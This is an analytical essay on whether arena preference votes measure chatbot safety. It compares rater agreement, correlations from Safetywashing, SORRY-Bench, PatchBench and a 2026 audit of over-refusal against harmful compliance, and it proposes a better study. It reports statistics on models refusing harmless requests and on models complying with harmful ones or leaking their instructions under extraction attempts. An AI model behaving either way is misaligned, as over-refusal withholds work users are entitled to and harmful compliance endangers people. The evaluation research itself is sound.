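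Raters don't necessarily agree about comparisons. In the April 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters on only about 63% of some 320 test comparisons, which covered helpfulness as well as harm. Chance agreement would be about 50%, which gives a kappa of 0.26. When three people labelled 202 answers for *PatchBench* as refusals or not, the kappas between them ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. But spotting a refusal is much easier than judging harm, so the difference in kappa is weak evidence of which format is better.

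A ranking can still put models in the right order when agreement is low. If researchers and raters each made random mistakes equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about a quarter of the time. A true preference of 80 to 20 would then appear as 65 to 35, and the gap between the models would shrink from 241 points to 110, but their order wouldn't change. Mistakes that most raters share, such as favoring curt refusals, are more serious because they can reverse the order, and collecting more votes won't correct them.

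Some evidence suggests that pairwise comparisons and absolute labels measure the same thing. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons, then applied it to a separate set of chatbot conversations in which people had labelled each reply as harmful or not. The harmful replies got significantly lower scores, so comparisons pick up much of what absolute labels record, at least when the difference is large. With data like Safe RLHF's, where the same raters gave both kinds of judgement, one could check this more closely by counting how often a rater labels A safe and B unsafe but then ranks B as less harmful.

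A comparison measures severity only when both answers are harmful, which is rare when both models usually answer safely. In the earlier example, out of 100 requests, model A complies with ten for insulting jokes and model B complies with two for workable poison instructions. Suppose these failures are independent and raters always pick the less harmful answer. In 1,000 requests, B wins the 98 where only A's answer is harmful. A wins the 18 where only B's answer is harmful, plus the two where both are, because an insulting joke is less harmful than poison instructions. B therefore leads by about 276 points, although most people would consider it the more dangerous model.

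Averaging 0–4 ratings can cause the same problem. If each joke gets a 1 and each recipe a 4, A averages 0.10 and B 0.08, so B still looks slightly safer. But the problem can be seen in the individual ratings, because B has two 4s and A has none. Comparisons could provide similar information if raters also recorded how strongly they preferred an answer. Anthropic's 2022 raters did, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

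At one stage about 20 people had produced some 80% of Anthropic's 2022 data, and the researchers had deliberately let the raters decide what counted as harmful. The scores therefore reflect what a small group of American crowdworkers found harmful. Each rater wrote their own conversations, so two raters rarely judged the same pair of answers. This makes it hard to tell whether their scores differ because they disagree about harm or because their prompts differed.

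Comparisons can hide disagreement even when everyone judges the same answers. Suppose one model gives a political insult and another gives dubious medical advice. If half the raters think the insult is worse and half think the advice is worse, the models tie. Yes-or-no labels, published separately for each group, could show whether everyone finds both answers harmful or each group objects to only one. Li and colleagues' benchmark includes DICES, a dataset built to study diversity in safety ratings, but a language model judges the answers there, and a single judge can't represent several groups at once.

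### What a better question fixes

Asking raters about harm removes the most obvious fault of arena votes, that a voter may choose an answer because it gives dangerous help. It also changes who votes. Anthropic paid its raters to attack the models, and they had no personal use for the help they requested, unlike someone who actually wants to track a former partner's phone.

Comparisons designed to measure harm also need far fewer votes, because every prompt can be relevant to safety. If 3% of Arena's prompts were safety-related, it would need about 271,000 votes to match the 8,135 harmlessness comparisons in *Constitutional AI*. Each of those comparisons involves two of 24 snapshots, so each snapshot appears in about 678 on average. That is enough to estimate the rating of an evenly matched snapshot to within about 26 Elo points either way, which can separate a cautious model from a reckless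 one but probably not two cautious models.

These comparisons can still miss over-refusal. A model that declined every hostile prompt with a polite explanation would score very well on harmlessness, even under the rule against evasion. If it also refused ordinary requests, a separate helpfulness score would show the problem, but harmless requests that merely sound dangerous may rarely appear in either set of conversations.

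In *PatchBench*, Canesse and colleagues tested repairs to Google's Gemma 4B on prompts that had produced harmful answers, on variants of those prompts, and on harmless prompts with similar wording or structure. The model refused 87.1% of the harmful prompts with one repair, AST, and 87.6% with another, AdaSteer. It answered 28.4% of the harmless prompts with AST and 86.7% with AdaSteer. A comparison limited to the harmful prompts would probably have rated the two repairs about equal.

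Comparisons are most useful for measuring harm after the responses have been labelled. An evaluator could label every answer as harmful or not and every refusal as justified or not, which would give rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal. They could then compare only the harmful answers, pooled from all the models, so that every comparison was about severity. This would extend *PatchBench*'s method to a ranking across models. People would still have to check a sample of the judge's choices, preferably people who disagree about what counts as harm.

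## Arena ranks checked against direct safety tests

The obvious way to find out whether arena scores reflect safety is to test the ranked models directly and compare the two orders. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, came close to doing this. They had arena scores and safety test results for overlapping sets of models, but their method compares each measure with general capability, not with the other measures. The link between arena scores and safety therefore has to be inferred. (*Style Outweighs Substance* did compare preferences with safety, but the preferences came from language-model judges.)

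### Arena scores as a measure of capability

Ren and colleagues suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure capability, which would let a developer present a more capable model as a safer one. They ran 26 open chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and gave each model a single capability score, the weighted sum of test results that varies most between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, which is 1 if the two rank the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed.

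One study treated arena scores as a benchmark of alignment with human preferences. Those scores had a correlation of 0.621 with capability and 0.615 with the computing power used to train the models. The capability tests correlated with each other at 0.675 on average, so the arena ranked these models almost as another capability test would have.

The paper doesn't report confidence intervals or how many of the 26 models had arena scores. If all of them did, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.621 runs from about 0.31 to 0.81. That interval is too narrow, because the models come from only eight families (eight of the models are versions of Qwen 1.5) and related models tend to get similar results. Counting each family as one observation would widen the interval to between −0.15 and 0.92.

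These are also old models, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, and none is proprietary. The figures are best read as history.

### The sign depends on the safety test

The safety benchmarks themselves had very different correlations with capability. If capability were the only thing linking arena scores to a safety test, their correlation would be the product of their two correlations with capability. Other links could move it up or down, but only within the limits

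a × s ± √((1 − a²) × (1 − s²))

where a is the arena's correlation with capability and s is the safety test's. The table applies this to Ren and colleagues' figures, with every test scored so that higher means safer.

| Safety test | Correlation with capability | Arena correlation from capability alone | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising everyday moral norms) | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.06 to 0.96 |
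| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.96 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 | −0.20 | −0.94 to 0.55 |
| Jailbreaks written by a language model | −0.43 | −0.27 | −0.97 to 0.44 |
| Sycophancy (repeating the user's opinion) | −0.67 | −0.41 | −1.00 to 0.17 |
| Knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.54 | −0.92 to −0.16 |

The limits are only approximate here because some models had no arena score, so the correlations don't all come from the same models. Even so, the published figures are compatible with either a positive or a negative correlation between arena scores and jailbreak resistance. Two of the paper's three jailbreak correlations are also too small to distinguish from zero with 26 models.

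Someone could probably make arena leaders look safer by choosing ETHICS, or less safe by choosing the weapons test. But the weapons test measures what a model knows, and a model may still refuse to share that knowledge. The negative correlation is therefore evidence of how much harm a model's answers could do if its refusals failed, not of how often they fail.

### What direct tests record

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests only refusals. Ten earlier datasets covered topics unevenly, with over three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm, so a model's average depended on which topics their builders had favoured. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests, ten for each of 44 topics. It also rewrites each request in 20 ways, such as in slang, Tamil or a cipher, which adds 8,800 more requests.

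An answer is labelled as fulfilment if it contains substantial help with the request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning, and as a refusal otherwise. Xie and colleagues collected over 7,000 human labels and used them to compare automated judges. Small models trained on those labels reached over 80% agreement with people, about the same as much larger models.

SORRY-Bench tested more than 50 language models. Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 refused most often, while Mistral's models fulfilled far more of the requests. Nearly all models refused most requests for harassment, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused to give legal advice. It is debatable whether it should have, and readers who think legal advice is harmless can leave that topic out of the score, which they can't do with an arena's vote total. But with only 440 prompts, a fulfilment rate of 30% has a margin of error of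 about four percentage points either way, and ten prompts per topic are too few to rank models on any single topic.

SORRY-Bench isn't designed to detect over-refusal. Libra-Leaderboard, Li and colleagues' project behind Safety Arena, combines 57 safety datasets but classifies only two as tests of oversensitivity to harmless prompts. About a third of the tasks had average scores above 0.9, which leaves little room to separate the 26 models. One of the 57 datasets is TruthfulQA, which closely tracked capability in Ren and colleagues' data.

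Even so, the safety order clearly differed from what one would expect of a capability ranking. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, fast model, came first in a field that included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Li and colleagues don't report a correlation between their safety and performance scores, so it's unclear how much the two orders differ overall. Although Haiku ranked first for safety, it did badly at keeping its instructions secret when users tried to extract them.

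### Whether over-refusal and harmful compliance trade off

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both errors in the same open models, using four benchmarks. The largest share of its evidence on refusals comes from OR-Bench, which has 80,359 harmless prompts that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, and ToxiGen, which has about 250,000 statements about demographic groups, half of them toxic. A language-model judge labelled each answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

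| Model | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Harmful compliance, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% | 17.1% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Jais-7B | 3.1% | 14.9% | 31.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% | 0.9% |

The models differ enormously, which is a point in favour of direct tests, since no one needs millions of votes to separate 0.3% from 29.7%. (A zero is less certain than it looks. No failures in 655 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%.)

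Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two errors, refusing harmless prompts and helping with harmful ones, are almost unrelated. Their correlation across 21 models is −0.032, with a 95% interval of about −0.46 to 0.41, but it depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model. An ordinary correlation compares the rates themselves instead of ranks, so an extreme case can dominate it. Airavata is by far the most extreme, because it refuses two in five harmless prompts and still helps with one in nine harmful ones. The paper's table lists 22 models, and leaving Airavata out changes their correlation on OR-Bench from −0.02 to −0.38. The Spearman correlation, which uses ranks, is −0.32 for all 22, with an interval of about −0.65 to 0.12.

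So there may well be a moderate trade-off: models that refuse more harmless prompts tend to help with fewer harmful ones. But the two Qwen models show that a model doesn't have to make one error to avoid the other. Even if arena scores perfectly measured how often a model refuses, which they don't, they would therefore be a poor guide to its safety.

### How reliable the direct tests are

If arena ranks disagree with a safety test, the test could be wrong. Al Hasan and Biswas had a second judge from a different developer relabel the answers. The two judges agreed closely on over-refusal (correlation 0.990, kappa 0.847) but much less on harmful compliance (correlation 0.356). One judge labeled Llama-3.1-8B's answers harmful for 0.11% of toxic ToxiGen prompts, and the other for 1.12%. They disagreed mostly about answers that gave partial help or included disclaimers.

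Noise in the judges' results limits how closely any ranking could correlate with them. If the two judges are equally noisy and make independent errors, a ranking that matched the models' true harmfulness perfectly would correlate with either judge's results at only √0.356, or about 0.60. A correlation of 0.4 between arena scores and one judge's harm rates might therefore reflect a fairly strong relationship that the judge's errors make look weaker.

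One of the researchers checked 50 XSTest answers on which the judges disagreed, and reports agreeing with one judge in 47 cases and with the other in 41. These counts should total at most 50, because the researcher could agree with only one judge on each answer, but they total 88. The paper also reports perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest, which would leave no disagreements to check. Given these contradictions, the check can't show which judge was right.

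The XSTest rates also look wrong. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, but every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/450, so the researchers seem to have divided by all 450 prompts instead of only the safe or unsafe ones. Correcting this would raise Llama-3-8B's over-refusal rate from 4.2% to 7.6% and DeepSeek-R1-7B's harmful compliance rate from 12.4% to 28%, which is close to its rate on OR-Bench.

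The choice of benchmark also matters. The models rank in a broadly similar order for over-refusal on OR-Bench and ToxiGen (Spearman correlation 0.82), though Jais refuses 3% of harmless prompts on one and 31% on the other. The correlation for harmful compliance is lower, at 0.63. DeepSeek-R1-32B has the second-worst harmful compliance rate on OR-Bench, at 15.7%, but one of the best on ToxiGen, at 0.01%. It would be unreasonable to expect arena ranks to agree with either benchmark better than the two benchmarks agree with each other.

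SORRY-Bench and the audit also give a curt refusal the same label as a considerate one that offers useful alternatives. One of the audited models, asked how to kill a Python process, declined and added that doing so without authorization might be illegal. The audit counts this as one over-refusal, but a voter would also react to the warning. SORRY-Bench counts a failed attempt to help as a refusal if it contains nothing useful, so a weak model can look safer than an equally willing strong one. If the jailbreak tests label failed attempts the same way, this may explain part of the negative correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance.

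Another advantage of Arena is that its prompts keep changing. Developers can train on a published list of dangerous requests until their models refuse exactly those. Li and colleagues try to prevent this by drawing a new sample of test prompts every quarter and publishing the old one.

### Reading a correlation between ranks

Suppose someone did publish a correlation between arena scores and safety, and it was high. The numbers below are invented.

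| Model | Arena score | Harmful compliance | Arena rank | Safety rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1520 | 4% | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1515 | 3% | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1510 | 2% | 3 | 2 |
| D | 1505 | 1% | 4 | 1 |
| E | 1450 | 8% | 5 | 5 |
| F | 1420 | 12% | 6 | 6 |
| G | 1380 | 18% | 7 | 7 |
| H | 1340 | 25% | 8 | 8 |
| I | 1300 | 33% | 9 | 9 |
| J | 1250 | 45% | 10 | 10 |

Without ties, the Spearman correlation for n models is

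1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

The rank differences for A to D are 3, 1, 1 and 3, and the rest are zero. The squares add up to 20, so the rank correlation is 1 − 120/990 = 0.88. Among the top four, though, the correlation is −1. A company choosing among these four by arena score would pick A, which gives harmful answers four times as often as D.

The high correlation comes from the bottom six models, which few buyers would consider. Correlation across a whole leaderboard mostly reflects differences of hundreds of points, but Arena's current top ten span only 26. Anyone using Arena to choose between leading models needs the correlation among those models, and an estimate from ten models will be very imprecise.

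Small samples are a problem even for the full range. If a dozen of the audited models also had arena scores, the observed correlation between those scores and harmful compliance could easily fall anywhere between −0.57 and 0.57, even if the true correlation were zero. Related models make the effective sample smaller. Li and colleagues found that models from the same developer had more similar safety results than models from different developers. Al Hasan and Biswas found the same for model families, but their table shows that results can change within a family. Over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 10.4% for Llama-2-7B to 0.3% for Llama-3.3-70B, while harmful compliance rose from zero to 4.4%.

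Capability needs separate treatment. In Ren and colleagues' data, a test like ETHICS would correlate with arena scores at about 0.51 through capability alone. An observed correlation of 0.51 would then show that capable models do well on both, and the arena score would add nothing to what a capability test already reveals. The usual correction is the partial correlation, which subtracts the part expected from capability and rescales the rest:

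(observed correlation − a × s) / √((1 − a²) × (1 − s²))

If the observed correlation were 0.70 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.19/0.446, or about 0.42, and the arena score would carry some extra information about performance on that test.

### A study that would settle the question

A direct comparison of arena scores with rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance for the same models is still needed. It would take about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. Arena ranks 427 models, so researchers should be able to find 85 that are still in service, preferably no more than five from any one developer. They would test each hosted model in the same weeks that its votes are collected, in case the developer changes it.

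Each model would answer 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones with similar wording. The requests would come from real conversations and stay unpublished until the study ends. If a model complied with 5% of the harmful requests, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points either way. The study would collect 170,000 answers in total, a small fraction of the 7.1 million in the 2026 audit, so there should be money left for people to check the judges. These people would label a random sample of answers, plus every answer to a harmful request on which two judges disagree. They would also grade the severity of harmful answers and separately record how models refused.

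The researchers should publish the correlations of arena scores with harmful compliance and with over-refusal separately, for all models and for the top 20. Because models from the same developer tend to be similar, they should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole developers instead of single models. The most informative test would be to leave out one developer at a time, predict its models' harmful-compliance rates from capability scores, and see whether adding arena scores reduces the prediction error. They should repeat this test for over-refusal, where arena scores might do better because voters can at least see when a model won't help them.
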